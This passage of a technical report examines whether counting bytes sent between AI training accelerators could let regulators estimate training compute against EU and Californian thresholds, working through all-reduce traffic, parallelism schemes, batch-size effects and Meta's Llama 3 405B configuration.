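# Interconnect byte volume as a measure of distributed training scale

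## What a byte meter would measure and how accelerators exchange data

Interconnect byte volume is the total data that the chips training an AI model send one another over the links between them. Developers train their largest models on thousands of accelerators, chips such as GPUs or TPUs that do the arithmetic of training. One chip could not hold such a model or finish the work in a reasonable time, so the chips split the job and exchange intermediate results throughout a run that may last weeks or months. An outsider might therefore be able to estimate the size of the run from a running total of that traffic. Such an estimate would matter mostly to people who write or check rules on AI, because several of those rules depend on the size of a training run and regulators have no instrument to measure it.

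### Thresholds and self-reported figures

EU and Californian law both measure the size of a training run by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties for its developer, once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 51*, sets this threshold and allows the Commission to change it. Enforcement of the Act's applicable rules began on 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also counts compute from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, so a developer can cross the threshold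 well after the original run has ended.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed European, American and British policy and found that all three jurisdictions relied on figures companies report themselves and had no independent technical means of checking them. California's legislators seem to have anticipated this problem. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and the department must consider, among other things, whether someone other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

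A developer usually estimates training compute in one of two ways, which the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* calls hardware-based and parameter-based. The hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached. The parameter-based estimate starts from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Both work well for the developer, who has the inputs. An inspector can count the chips in a building but can't tell from the count how many hours they spent training one model.

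The proposal is to fit each accelerator with a byte meter, which counts the total bytes the accelerator sends or receives over its links, and to estimate the scale of training from that count. In ordinary training, accelerators exchange a block of data about as large as the model each time they update it, so the total grows with both the number of parameters and the number of updates.

"Size" can mean at least three things here. The parameter count (P) is the number of adjustable values in the model. The cluster size is the number of accelerators working together on the run. Training compute (C) is the number of operations, and it is the only one of the three that appears in the European and Californian thresholds. Runs with the same training compute can differ in the other two. A thousand chips running for a hundred days do as many operations as ten thousand identical chips running equally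 efficiently for ten days, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large model trained on less. A byte meter could therefore be good evidence of one of these quantities and poor evidence of another.

### One training step

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting the next token. Training repeats a cycle called the optimizer step many times, and each step ends with one update of the model's parameters.

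When several full copies of the model, or replicas, train together, each receives its own portion of text at the start of the step. In the forward pass, the replica runs the text through the model's layers in order, predicts the next words and scores its predictions against the actual ones. In the backward pass, it goes through the layers in reverse and calculates how a small change in each parameter would have affected the score. The result is the gradient, a list with one number per parameter for the direction and strength of its adjustment.

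At this point the replicas have different gradients, because each has processed different text. They synchronize by summing or averaging these gradients, typically with an all-reduce, which sums the data of all participants and gives each one the result. Every replica then applies the same update, so all of them hold identical parameters after the step. A run has K such steps. The global batch (T) is the number of tokens the whole cluster processes per step.

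Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated the data entering and leaving one replica of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. They assumed that a replica occupies 128 Nvidia H100 accelerators and that each number in the gradient takes two bytes. At each step, the replica receives about 278 kilobytes of text, sends out about 810 gigabytes of gradient, and receives the same amount of combined gradient back. With a step every 6.2 seconds, this averages 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.

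They compared this with inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. A group of 128 chips doing inference would need to receive only about 85 kilobytes of tokens per second, some 1.5 million times less. The comparison assumes that replicas exchange full, uncompressed gradients at every step. Scher and Thiergart think known techniques could probably reduce training traffic by a factor of 10,000, though this figure is rough because it comes from multiplying the results of separate experiments. Even with that reduction, training would move about 150 times as much data between groups of chips as inference does. That gap makes a byte meter worth taking seriously, at least for telling training from inference.

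Telling a large training run from a small one is harder because the gradient at each step has one entry per parameter, no matter how much text went into it. A replica that has processed a thousand tokens sends as many entries as one that has processed a million.

Compute behaves differently. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6PD,

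where D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting operations. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two. The backward pass costs about twice as much, since it has to calculate how the error depends both on the parameters and on the values passing between layers, and this adds four. By this formula a model of 405 billion parameters reaches the European threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens and the Californian one after about 41 trillion. A model a tenth the size needs 41 trillion tokens just to reach the European line.

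Since every step consumes T tokens, D = TK, and the formula becomes C ≈ 6PTK. Gradient traffic grows with P and K but not with T. So even with a perfect count of gradient bytes, anyone comparing the run with a legal threshold would still need to find the global batch size, T, some other way.

### Four ways to divide the work

The cycle above is data parallelism, in which replicas process different data and combine their gradients. A common variant, sharded data parallelism, saves memory by having each accelerator store only part of the parameters and fetch the rest when needed. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within each layer across several accelerators, which must merge their partial results many times in a single step. Pipeline parallelism puts successive groups of layers on different accelerators, so each group sends its output to the next during the forward pass and receives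 gradients back during the backward pass. Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few for each token. It places the experts on different accelerators and sends each token to the accelerators that hold the experts it needs.

Large runs combine these methods. The 128 chips in the Llama example hold a single copy of the model between them, so they exchange data with one another and with the chips holding other copies. A meter on any one chip would add all this traffic together. The total would be hard to interpret, because traffic from tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism grows with the number of tokens, while gradient traffic does not. Mixture-of-experts models add a further mismatch between compute and gradient traffic, because their compute depends on the parameters active for each token, which may be a small share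 of the total, while replicas must combine gradients for all the parameters.

### The links

Accelerators exchange data over two networks with very different speeds. The scale-up network, which in Nvidia's version is NVLink, connects the chips within a server or rack. The scale-out network connects servers and racks to one another over either InfiniBand, a technology built for supercomputers, or a fast form of the Ethernet used in offices. A third kind of link, PCIe, connects an accelerator to the rest of its server, including the main processor and often the card that connects the server to the scale-out network.

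Published speeds for these links can mislead because they use different units and count directions differently. Nvidia gives the H100's NVLink bandwidth as 900 gigabytes per second, which adds both directions together, so the chip can send 450 gigabytes per second. InfiniBand and Ethernet ports are rated in bits, eight to the byte, and in one direction only. A 400-gigabit port, the usual kind in H100 clusters, therefore sends 50 gigabytes per second, a ninth of what NVLink can. The H100's PCIe connection carries about 64 gigabytes per second each way. Newer hardware is faster. Nvidia lists NVLink bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second for its Blackwell chips and 3.6 for the Rubin generation, again with both directions added, and 800-gigabit network ports are on the market.

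Developers divide the work to suit these speeds. Tensor parallelism, which exchanges data most often, normally stays on NVLink. The gradients that replicas exchange travel further and usually cross the scale-out network. The choice of links to meter therefore matters a great deal. The 1.5-million-fold gap between training and inference appears only in traffic between groups of chips. Inside a group, inference on a large model also splits layers across accelerators and keeps the fast links busy, so Scher and Thiergart doubt that traffic within a server would distinguish the two activities. Adding up the traffic on every link on the chip can also mislead, because in many servers a byte bound for the scale-out network crosses PCIe first and would be counted twice.

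All these speeds are capacities. An article in Lawfare lists a chip's communication bandwidth with other chips among the things that make compute easy to quantify, and anyone can look up that bandwidth on a data sheet. Only a meter that counts the bytes a chip sends would show how much of the capacity is used. A port rated at 50 gigabytes per second could send 4.3 million gigabytes in a day or none at all. If each of the 128 chips in the Llama example has such a port, the gradients take up, on average, about 2 percent of what the ports could carry.

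### Where the idea comes from

Proposals to monitor AI chips predate interest in measuring their traffic. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggested that the chips' firmware occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters in memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector could later examine a sample of the chips and check that the snapshots matched the transcripts. Total training compute is the first item on Shavit's list of facts a verifier could establish this way. The links between chips play a minor part in the scheme, helping to decide which hardware to monitor, because data-center accelerators have much higher bandwidth to one another than gaming GPUs do.

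The idea of using counters appears in a 2024 paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization. According to Ansari, the paper pointed out that H100 chips already have performance counters for arithmetic operations, NVLink bandwidth and PCIe bandwidth, among other things, and that chipmakers could adapt these for governance. A licence could then set a maximum value for a counter. In this proposal, network traffic is one of several things worth counting and has no special link to model size.

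Scher and Thiergart describe a more definite use for it in an appendix entry on signatures of high-level chip measures. An inspector would get temporary access to a data center's code to confirm that it was running approved work, such as serving a known model. During that time, the inspector would record power draw, network activity and similar readings to train a classifier. Afterwards the inspector would rely on the readings alone, asking to see the code again only if they drifted from the pattern. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility as high, with less than two years of development, but they aren't sure how stable such signatures would be over time. The classifier's output would indicate whether the chips were doing the same sort of work as before, without estimating the size of that work.

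*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "compute accounting", in which meters on the chip would track clock cycles or other signs of computational activity and cryptographically sign the readings. It treats communication patterns separately, as clues to the kind of work a cluster is doing and the forms of parallelism it uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes network taps between accelerators, which would capture the data itself so it could be checked against what the operator declared. The taps would collect far more information than a running total of bytes and would require far more trust in whoever handles the captured data.

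None of these proposals uses cumulative bytes as its only measure of training scale. The nearest ones cap the bandwidth between groups of chips, to make large training runs impractically slow, or use network activity as one input to a classifier. With a byte meter, regulators would have to estimate the number of operations from the number of bytes. They wouldn't need that estimate for a cap, which only has to slow training enough, or for a classifier, which only has to identify the type of work correctly.

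A chip that can count its own operations has much less need of a byte meter, because an operation count is much closer to the quantity the laws use. However, the count would include calculations that chips often repeat during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10^25 operations for which the hardware performed 1.5 × 10^25. The repetition would inflate this count, but the replicas would still exchange the same gradients once per step.

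The better argument for measuring bytes is that a verifier could in principle do it without trusting the accelerator. Interconnect traffic has to leave the chip, so separate equipment can measure it on the cable. Ansari considers today's performance counters the weakest basis for metering against an operator who wants to mislead, because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging. Ansari also cites an estimate that purpose-built metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years before enough of the new chips are in use. Baker and colleagues think some network taps could be retrofitted to chips already in service, but someone still has to design and manufacture suitable taps or find existing equipment that would work. The strongest versions would also need new hardware around the chip.

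## Calculating gradient traffic: model size shows, cluster size does not

Traffic is easiest to calculate for plain data parallelism, where every accelerator holds a complete copy of the model and sends only gradients. The number of replicas, n, therefore equals the number of accelerators. For a model with P parameters and w bytes per gradient entry, the gradient takes up wP bytes. The number of bytes each accelerator sends depends on how the group sums the gradients.

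In the crudest method, every accelerator would send its whole gradient to all the others, and each would then compute the same sum. With 1,000 accelerators, each would send 999 copies of its gradient at every step. Training software avoids this because other methods get the same result with much less traffic.

### Ring all-reduce on four accelerators

Ring all-reduce is the usual choice for large gradients. Patarasuk and Yuan (2009), in *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations*, built it from existing techniques for scientific computing clusters. For example, in a ring of four accelerators, A, B, C and D, each sends only to the next. Each splits its gradient into four equal segments.

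B sends its version of one segment to C. C adds its own numbers and passes the sum to D, which adds its own and passes the result to A. After A adds its numbers, it holds the complete sum for that segment. The other three segments travel around the circle at the same time from different starting points, so after three rounds each accelerator holds one finished segment. This half of the operation is the reduce-scatter. In the other half, the all-gather, the finished segments travel around the circle for three more rounds, with no adding, until every accelerator has all four.

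Each accelerator has now sent six segments, each a quarter of the gradient, or one and a half gradients in total. With n accelerators there are n segments and 2(n − 1) rounds, so

bytes sent per accelerator per step = 2wP(n − 1)/n.

*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on how training text turns into network traffic, uses a small model with 128 million parameters and two bytes per gradient entry, so its gradient is 256 megabytes. In a ring of four accelerators, each segment would be 64 megabytes, and each accelerator would send 384 megabytes and receive 384 megabytes per step. A meter that added both directions would read 768 megabytes.

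For large n, the formula approaches 2wP, or two full gradients. Scher and Thiergart allowed for half that in their Llama example, where each replica sent its gradient only once. Their count fits a system in which something other than the replicas adds the gradients. In a ring, the replicas add the gradients themselves and also pass on one another's results.

### The minimum traffic for an exact sum

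Patarasuk and Yuan proved that, under certain assumptions, no algorithm can use fewer bytes. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives a short version of the argument.

Each of the n accelerators starts with its own value for a given gradient entry, and each message carries one number, which may be a sum of several values. No accelerator can have the complete total until the values from all the others have reached it, which takes at least n − 1 messages. Only one accelerator can have the total at that point, and each of the other n − 1 still needs at least one more message, so the entry takes at least 2(n − 1) messages altogether. The same holds for every entry, so the accelerators must send an average of at least 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the gradient each, which is exactly what the ring sends.

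The proof assumes that the participants don't compress the data, that the entries are independent of one another, and that the accelerators do the adding. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that switches able to add numbers can cut the accelerators' share by about half. Where the assumptions hold, a meter reading puts a ceiling on how much model updating took place, measured as the model's size times the number of synchronizations.

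The ceiling applies to the group's average, though, and an individual accelerator can be well below it. The main alternative to the ring is a tree. Accelerators at the bottom send their gradients up to a parent, which adds its own and sends the sum further up. When the total reaches the top, it travels back down the same branches. Every branch carries one gradient up and one down, and a tree of n accelerators has n − 1 branches, so the total traffic is the same as in a ring, but it is spread unevenly. An accelerator at the bottom sends one gradient per step, while one in the middle with two children sends three, one up and two down. Readings from two chips could therefore differ by a factor of three, so an inspector would do better to average over many chips than to rely on one.

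Trees are faster when messages are small. Avesani and colleagues' formulas give about 20 consecutive steps for a balanced tree of 1,024 accelerators and 2,046 for a ring. A ring is usually faster for large messages, such as the gigabytes of gradients from a large language model, because it keeps all the links busy at once. In tests on 128 processors, Patarasuk and Yuan found that their ring was faster than the standard algorithm once the data exceeded 256 kilobytes.

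Many clusters also sum gradients within each server before sending anything across the scale-out network. Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues (2026) warn in *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Training Network Fabrics*, a draft internet standard, that this changes the amount of data on the network even when the gradient is the same size. They ask testers to log which algorithm the software picked and to separately report the traffic that crosses the network.

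In a server with eight accelerators, each accelerator first sends seven-eighths of a gradient to its neighbors in the server, after which it holds one-eighth of the gradient, summed over the server. It then sends about a quarter of a gradient to combine that eighth with its counterparts in other servers. Finally, it sends another seven-eighths inside the server to share the result. The total is still about two gradients, but only an eighth of that traffic leaves the server, so a meter on the scale-out port alone would miss most of it.

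### Why the count barely depends on cluster size

The number of accelerators, n, enters the formula only through (n − 1)/n, which is close to one even for small clusters. A model with 70 billion parameters and two bytes per gradient entry has a gradient of 140 gigabytes, and the traffic is as follows.

| Accelerators (n) | Gigabytes sent per accelerator per step |
|---|---|
| 2 | 140.0 |
| 4 | 210.0 |
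| 8 | 245.0 |
| 64 | 275.6 |
| 1,024 | 279.7 |
| 16,384 | 280.0 |

A cluster of 16,384 accelerators is 2,048 times larger than a cluster of 8, but its reading is only 14 percent higher. Beyond a thousand or so accelerators, the differences are too small to use. A verifier would need a meter accurate to better than a tenth of a percent to tell 1,024 accelerators from 16,384, and would also have to know the parameter count that precisely. A model with 70.06 billion parameters on 1,024 accelerators produces the same reading as one with 70 billion on 16,384.

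Adding an accelerator to the ring makes the segments smaller but increases the number of rounds. These effects nearly cancel, so developers can enlarge a cluster without giving each chip much more data to send. This makes the ring efficient, but it also means that verifiers can't infer the number of chips from the traffic per chip. They have to get it another way, such as from an inspection or the pattern of which chips communicate with each other.

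What the reading does depend on is the size of the model and the number of updates. Over a run of K steps, each accelerator sends a total of

B ≈ 2wPK.

A single total gives only the product of P and K. Training a 70-billion-parameter model for 50,000 steps produces the same total as training a 7-billion-parameter model for 500,000. More frequent readings could help separate P from K. Avesani and colleagues describe gradient traffic as a burst at the end of each step, with quieter computation between bursts, so reading the meter every second or so might show the individual steps. The number of bursts would then give K, and the size of each would give P.

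### From bytes to operations

For a dense model, training compute is C ≈ 6PTK. Since B ≈ 2wPK, the product PK equals B/(2w). Putting this into the formula for compute gives

C ≈ 3TB/w.

P, K and the number of accelerators no longer appear, so a verifier wouldn't have to separate P from K. The remaining quantities are the meter reading, the number of bytes per gradient entry, and the global batch, T.

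Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^23 operations. With a global batch of 4 million tokens, the run takes 500,000 steps, and each accelerator sends 140 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Raising the batch to 16 million tokens cuts the run to 125,000 steps and the traffic to 35 petabytes per accelerator. The byte volume falls by a factor of four even though the model, the data and the number of operations stay the same.

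The same traffic reading can also correspond to very different amounts of computation, depending on the batch size. A reading of 140 petabytes at two bytes per entry corresponds to 8.4 × 10^23 operations if the batch was 4 million tokens and 3.4 × 10^24 if it was 16 million. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports batches of up to 94.4 million tokens in training the larger of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a batch of that size, the same reading would correspond to 2 × 10^25 operations for a dense model, which is twice the European threshold, whereas the smallest estimate is less than a tenth of it.

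The value of w adds a smaller uncertainty. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the Allen Institute for AI that sums gradients in a four-byte format. DeepSeek sends the gradients of its expert layers in a two-byte format, which halves their volume. Implementation details also change the formula's constant. Olmo-core does a full all-reduce of the four-byte gradients, and when the accelerators split the work of updating the parameters, they then do an all-gather of the new parameters, normally at two bytes each. This brings the total to about ten bytes per parameter held on the chip, compared with four from the simple formula with w = 2.

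The formula also needs a correction for mixture-of-experts models, because it overstates their compute by the ratio of total to active parameters. Motif 3, described in Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026), has 314 billion parameters and uses 13.2 billion per token, a ratio of about 24. Its pretraining on 12.5 trillion tokens took roughly 10^24 operations. A verifier who assumed it was a dense model of the same total size would calculate 2.4 × 10^25, well over the European threshold.

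### Batch size is a choice

The batch size doesn't have to stay close to any known value, partly because of gradient accumulation. An accelerator can process several small portions of text, called micro-batches, one after another, add up the gradients in its own memory, and synchronize only after the last one. The global batch can therefore be much larger than what fits into the cluster's memory at once.

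In the tutorial by Avesani and colleagues, one accelerator can hold 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 32,768 tokens in total. The developer wants a global batch of 524,288 tokens, so a single accelerator would have to process 16 micro-batches before each update. Eight accelerators need only two each, followed by one all-reduce of the 256-megabyte gradient. If they processed 20 each instead, the batch and the compute per step would be ten times larger, but the all-reduce would be the same size. Training software ordinarily supports this gradient accumulation, which is useful when memory is short or the network is slow.

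Developers have reason to limit batch size, because beyond a certain point extra tokens in a batch improve the update very little, and the run needs more data to reach the same quality. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) compares batch sizes of 1,024, 512 and 256 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens. The smaller batches gave better results for the same number of tokens. LLM-jp-4's Japanese developers still chose 512 for the first phase of dense training, because 256 didn't run efficiently on the number of GPUs they planned to use. All three runs needed about the same number of operations, but by the formula for gradient traffic, the run with the smallest batch would have sent four times as many bytes as the one with the largest.

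This pressure narrows the plausible range of batch sizes but does not fix a value. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between the number of tokens and the number of steps, and finds that the most data-efficient batch size rises as the model improves. Many developers therefore increase the batch size during a run. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026) reports that GPT-3's batch size rose from 32,000 tokens to 3.2 million. In experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters, Li and colleagues also found that varying the batch size by their method made training 6 to 15 percent more compute-efficient than keeping it constant, which gives developers a reason to vary it more.

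If the batch size changes during training, T in the formula must be its average over all steps. For a run like GPT-3's, the final batch size would be too high and the initial one far too low. DeepSeek-V4's largest batch is about thirty times GPT-3's, and the range may widen. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that moving data between chips will limit the largest training runs, and list bigger batches among the few ways to raise that limit.

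A verifier could infer the batch from timing. The time between two gradient bursts, multiplied by the number of accelerators and their actual working speed, gives the operations in one step, and dividing by 6P gives the batch. But multiplying the number of accelerators and their speed by the length of the run gives the training compute directly, without the bytes. Developers already use this hardware-based estimate.

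A verifier without such figures can still use the formula to set bounds. If nobody would plausibly train a given kind of model with a batch below 1 million tokens, then 140 petabytes at two bytes per entry implies at least 2.1 × 10^23 operations for a dense model trained with plain data parallelism. An upper bound is harder to defend because it depends on the largest batch a developer might use, and the record batch size keeps rising. Yet a regulator would need the upper bound to confirm that a run stayed below a threshold.

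### Sharded data parallelism

Plain data parallelism is a useful starting point, but it requires the whole model to fit on each accelerator, and a 70-billion-parameter model wouldn't. Tao and colleagues count 18 bytes of memory per parameter in a typical setup: two for the working copy of the parameter, four for its gradient, four for a more precise copy, and eight for two running averages that the optimizer keeps. That comes to 1.26 terabytes for 70 billion parameters, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes.

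When the weights, gradients and optimizer state don't fit in one accelerator's memory, one solution is to split the model's arithmetic across accelerators, which creates its own traffic. The other is sharded data parallelism, in which each accelerator stores a slice of this data. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a widely used version, calculates the traffic for different degrees of sharding.

Sharding only the gradients and the optimizer state adds no traffic. An all-reduce consists of a reduce-scatter and an all-gather, and the parameter update can happen between them. After the reduce-scatter, each accelerator has the summed gradient for its own slice of the parameters and updates that slice. The all-gather then distributes the new parameters instead of the summed gradients. If parameters and gradients take the same number of bytes, the volume is still about 2wP.

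If the accelerators also shard the parameters, no chip has the whole model, so each fetches the missing slices layer by layer. It fetches them in the forward pass, discards them to free memory, and fetches them again in the backward pass. With the reduce-scatter of the gradients, this makes three transfers of size wP, or 1.5 times the traffic of plain data parallelism. In the 70-billion-parameter example, each accelerator would send about 420 gigabytes per step and 210 petabytes over 500,000 steps.

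This figure assumes one micro-batch per step. *Revisiting Parameter Server in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how, for every micro-batch, FSDP (PyTorch's version of full sharding) gathers the parameters in the forward pass, gathers them again in the backward pass, and then reduce-scatters the gradients. With m micro-batches, the traffic per step is about 3mwP. Eight micro-batches would bring the example to 3.4 terabytes per step, twelve times as much as plain data parallelism with the same model and global batch. A verifier who applied C ≈ 3TB/w to such a run would overestimate its compute by a factor of twelve.

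Tao and colleagues moved away from full sharding partly because of this repetition. On a server with eight GPUs, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 19 billion total parameters and raised the global batch from about 131,000 tokens to 4.2 million by adding micro-batches. The share of the chips' peak speed that went into useful arithmetic rose from 25 to 41 percent with one synchronization per step, but only from 26 to 30 percent with full sharding. This is consistent with full sharding moving the parameters again for each micro-batch. However, they ran each configuration once and didn't measure communication, so the results are only indirect evidence about bytes.

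Other systems fall between these cases. Motif 3's developers reduce-scattered gradients after every micro-batch but combined them across replicas only after the last, and they gathered some of the expert parameters just once per step. *FCDP* (2026) caches the parameters from the forward pass instead of fetching them again from other servers, which cuts traffic between servers by a third. *ZeRO++* (2023) stores an extra copy of the parameters within each server and compresses what it still has to send, which reduces traffic between servers from three times the size of the model to three-quarters of it. All of these can train the same model on the same data, so the bytes per update depend on the software and its settings, and a verifier would have to find out both.

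Full sharding with many micro-batches suits metering in one respect, because the traffic repeats with every micro-batch and so grows with the number of tokens, as compute does. Accumulating more micro-batches would raise the measured traffic per step in proportion, whereas in plain data parallelism it would leave that traffic unchanged. The remaining unknown is the number of tokens an accelerator processes per micro-batch, which the chip's memory limits.

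### Adding up every meter

One accelerator's reading contains almost no information about n, so a verifier might add up the readings from all the meters in a data center. For a plain data-parallel run, the sum is nB, or about 2wPKn, which grows with the cluster.

However, the sum isn't a better measure of compute, because it grows with the number of accelerators even when the amount of training stays the same. For the 70-billion-parameter run with a batch of 4 million tokens, the meters would add up to about 143 exabytes (an exabyte is a thousand petabytes) on 1,024 accelerators and 287 exabytes on 2,048. Both clusters would do the same 8.4 × 10^23 operations, and the larger one would take about half the time if it ran equally efficiently.

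Rewriting the formula in terms of the sum makes the difficulty plain:

C ≈ 3(T/n)(nB)/w.

The verifier now needs T/n, the number of tokens each accelerator processes per step, which the developer can set as freely as the global batch by using gradient accumulation. The sum is more useful for a fully sharded run that fetches parameters for every micro-batch. If each accelerator processes b tokens per micro-batch, compute is about 2b(nB)/w, and memory limits b. The verifier would still have to establish that the run used this scheme throughout, without caching or compression.

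Adding up meter readings also requires knowing which accelerators belonged to the same run. Suppose the meters on a data center's 1,024 accelerators total 143 exabytes. The accelerators may have trained one 70-billion-parameter model together, as above, or two groups of 512 may each have trained a separate model of that size, with the same batch size and amount of data. Traffic per accelerator hardly depends on group size, so the totals in the two cases would agree to within about a tenth of a percent, although the second case would involve twice as many operations. The thresholds in the European and Californian laws apply to individual models, so a regulator would have to separate the groups before comparing either one with the legal limit. The regulator could then find the size of each cluster by counting its chips, without using the byte totals.

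## Calculating the traffic of split models: tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism

When developers split a model across accelerators, the accelerators exchange not only gradients but also activations, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next. A transformer (the design behind nearly all large language models) represents each token between layers as a list of h numbers, where h is the width of the model.

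In the small model from the tutorial by Avesani and colleagues, h is 768. Each accelerator processes 32,768 tokens at a time, so at two bytes per number the activations between two layers take up about 50 megabytes. Doubling the number of tokens would increase the activations to about 100 megabytes but leave the gradient at 256 megabytes.

### Tensor parallelism

Each transformer layer has an attention block, which combines information across tokens, followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks mostly multiply activations by large parameter matrices. *Megatron-LM* (2019) describes how to divide these matrices among accelerators so that they rarely have to wait for one another.

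The feed-forward block applies two matrices in sequence. Each accelerator holds some of the columns of the first matrix and the matching rows of the second. It can multiply by both without communicating with the others, but it ends up with only a partial sum for every output value, so the group needs an all-reduce. The attention block splits in much the same way and also ends with one all-reduce. The backward pass needs two more, which makes four per layer.

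Each of these costs 2(t − 1)/t times the size of the activations, where t is the number of accelerators that share the layer. A follow-up paper, *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), adds up the four. With w bytes per value, the result is

bytes sent per accelerator per layer = 8wh(t − 1)/t × number of tokens.

The parameter count doesn't appear in the formula for tensor-parallel traffic. In the tutorial's 12-layer model, each accelerator in a group of eight would send about 4.2 gigabytes for every 32,768 tokens, while an all-reduce of the whole gradient across eight accelerators requires each to send only 448 megabytes. The tensor traffic also recurs with every micro-batch. Avesani and colleagues put the interval between all-reduces at 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and 3 milliseconds in the backward pass.

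To save memory, many developers discard activations after the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (2024) counts two additional all-reduces per layer for this, which raises the total from four to six and the traffic by half. Very large tensor groups also depart from the formula. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that it is best to cut the matrices along both dimensions for such groups, and that the traffic per accelerator then falls with the square root of the group's size.

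### Pipeline parallelism

A pipeline stage is a group of consecutive layers. Activations and their gradients are the same size, so each boundary between stages carries wh bytes per token in each direction. In the tutorial's example, that is about 50 megabytes forward and 50 back. Cutting the batch into smaller micro-batches makes the messages smaller and more numerous without changing their total size.

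This is far less than tensor traffic, because a stage passes on its activations only once, after its last layer. The number of layers affects the total only through the number of boundaries. Developers can add boundaries by interleaving, which gives each accelerator several separate chunks of the model instead of one continuous block. Interleaving shortens the time accelerators wait for work, but with v chunks per accelerator the pipeline traffic is v times as large.

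When developers combine tensor and pipeline parallelism, all t accelerators in a stage hold the same activations after the final all-reduce. The follow-up Megatron paper describes how to avoid sending a full copy from each one to its counterpart in the next stage. Each accelerator sends a different 1/t of the activations across the scale-out network, and the receivers reassemble the whole over NVLink with an all-gather. With eight accelerators, this removes seven-eighths of the pipeline traffic from the network between servers. The all-gather adds the same amount to NVLink, so the total byte count across both networks does not change.

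### Expert parallelism

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router picks k experts for each token. The token's activations go to those experts and the results come back, and the backward pass sends gradients both ways too. Each of these four transfers per expert layer is an all-to-all, in which every participant sends different data to each of the others.

If the load is balanced and the experts are spread over e accelerators, each accelerator sends 4kwh(e − 1)/e bytes per token per expert layer. Avesani and colleagues calculate this for one expert per token and eight accelerators, with the same 50 megabytes of activations as before. Each all-to-all comes to 44 megabytes and each layer to 175 megabytes. Doubling the total number of experts would double the expert parameters and their gradients but would not change this traffic.

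Routers choose experts while the model runs, so nobody can calculate in advance exactly how much data each pair of accelerators will exchange. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, call this traffic semi-predictable. They recorded the four all-to-alls in one layer of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The second had the same traffic as the first with senders and receivers swapped, and the backward pass repeated the pattern. The traffic also becomes more even as training proceeds, because developers train the router to spread tokens across the experts. An accelerator whose experts are popular returns more results than the others, so an average over the group is more reliable than a reading from one accelerator.

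Adding the expert and pipeline formulas together can overcount traffic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that if a token's next expert is on a different pipeline stage, a single transfer serves both purposes.

### Splitting long texts

Sequence parallelism and context parallelism divide the activations by position in the text, and people use the names loosely. One common version refines tensor parallelism to save memory and moves about as many bytes. Another, from *Sequence Parallelism* (2021), gives each accelerator a different part of the text and needs communication only in the attention block, where tokens in one part must refer to tokens in another. *Sequence Parallelism* calculates that this version also moves the same volume as tensor parallelism. Newer models can need much less, as the Llama example below shows.

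### The Llama configuration

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model that Scher and Thiergart used as their example, in enough detail to calculate these volumes for a real run. The model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Each layer runs across the eight accelerators of one server, and 16 servers form a pipeline, so one replica takes up 128 accelerators. Meta trained with 64 replicas in one configuration and 128 in another, both with a global batch of about 16.8 million tokens.

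With 128 replicas, each replica processes 131,072 tokens per step. At two bytes per value, the activations for these tokens take up 4.3 gigabytes at any point between layers. In an all-reduce among eight accelerators, each accelerator sends 1.75 times that amount, or 7.5 gigabytes. Each layer requires four all-reduces, so each accelerator sends 30 gigabytes per layer. An accelerator holds an average of 7.9 layers, so it sends 237 gigabytes of tensor-parallel traffic per step.

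Each accelerator only has to synchronize gradients for the parameters it holds. Splitting 405 billion parameters over 128 accelerators leaves each with about 3.2 billion, whose gradient takes up 6.3 gigabytes. The all-reduce across replicas roughly doubles the traffic to 12.6 gigabytes per accelerator. In general, splitting each replica over more accelerators reduces the gradient traffic per accelerator proportionally.

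| Per accelerator per step | 128 replicas (16,384 accelerators) | 64 replicas (8,192 accelerators) |
|---|---|---|
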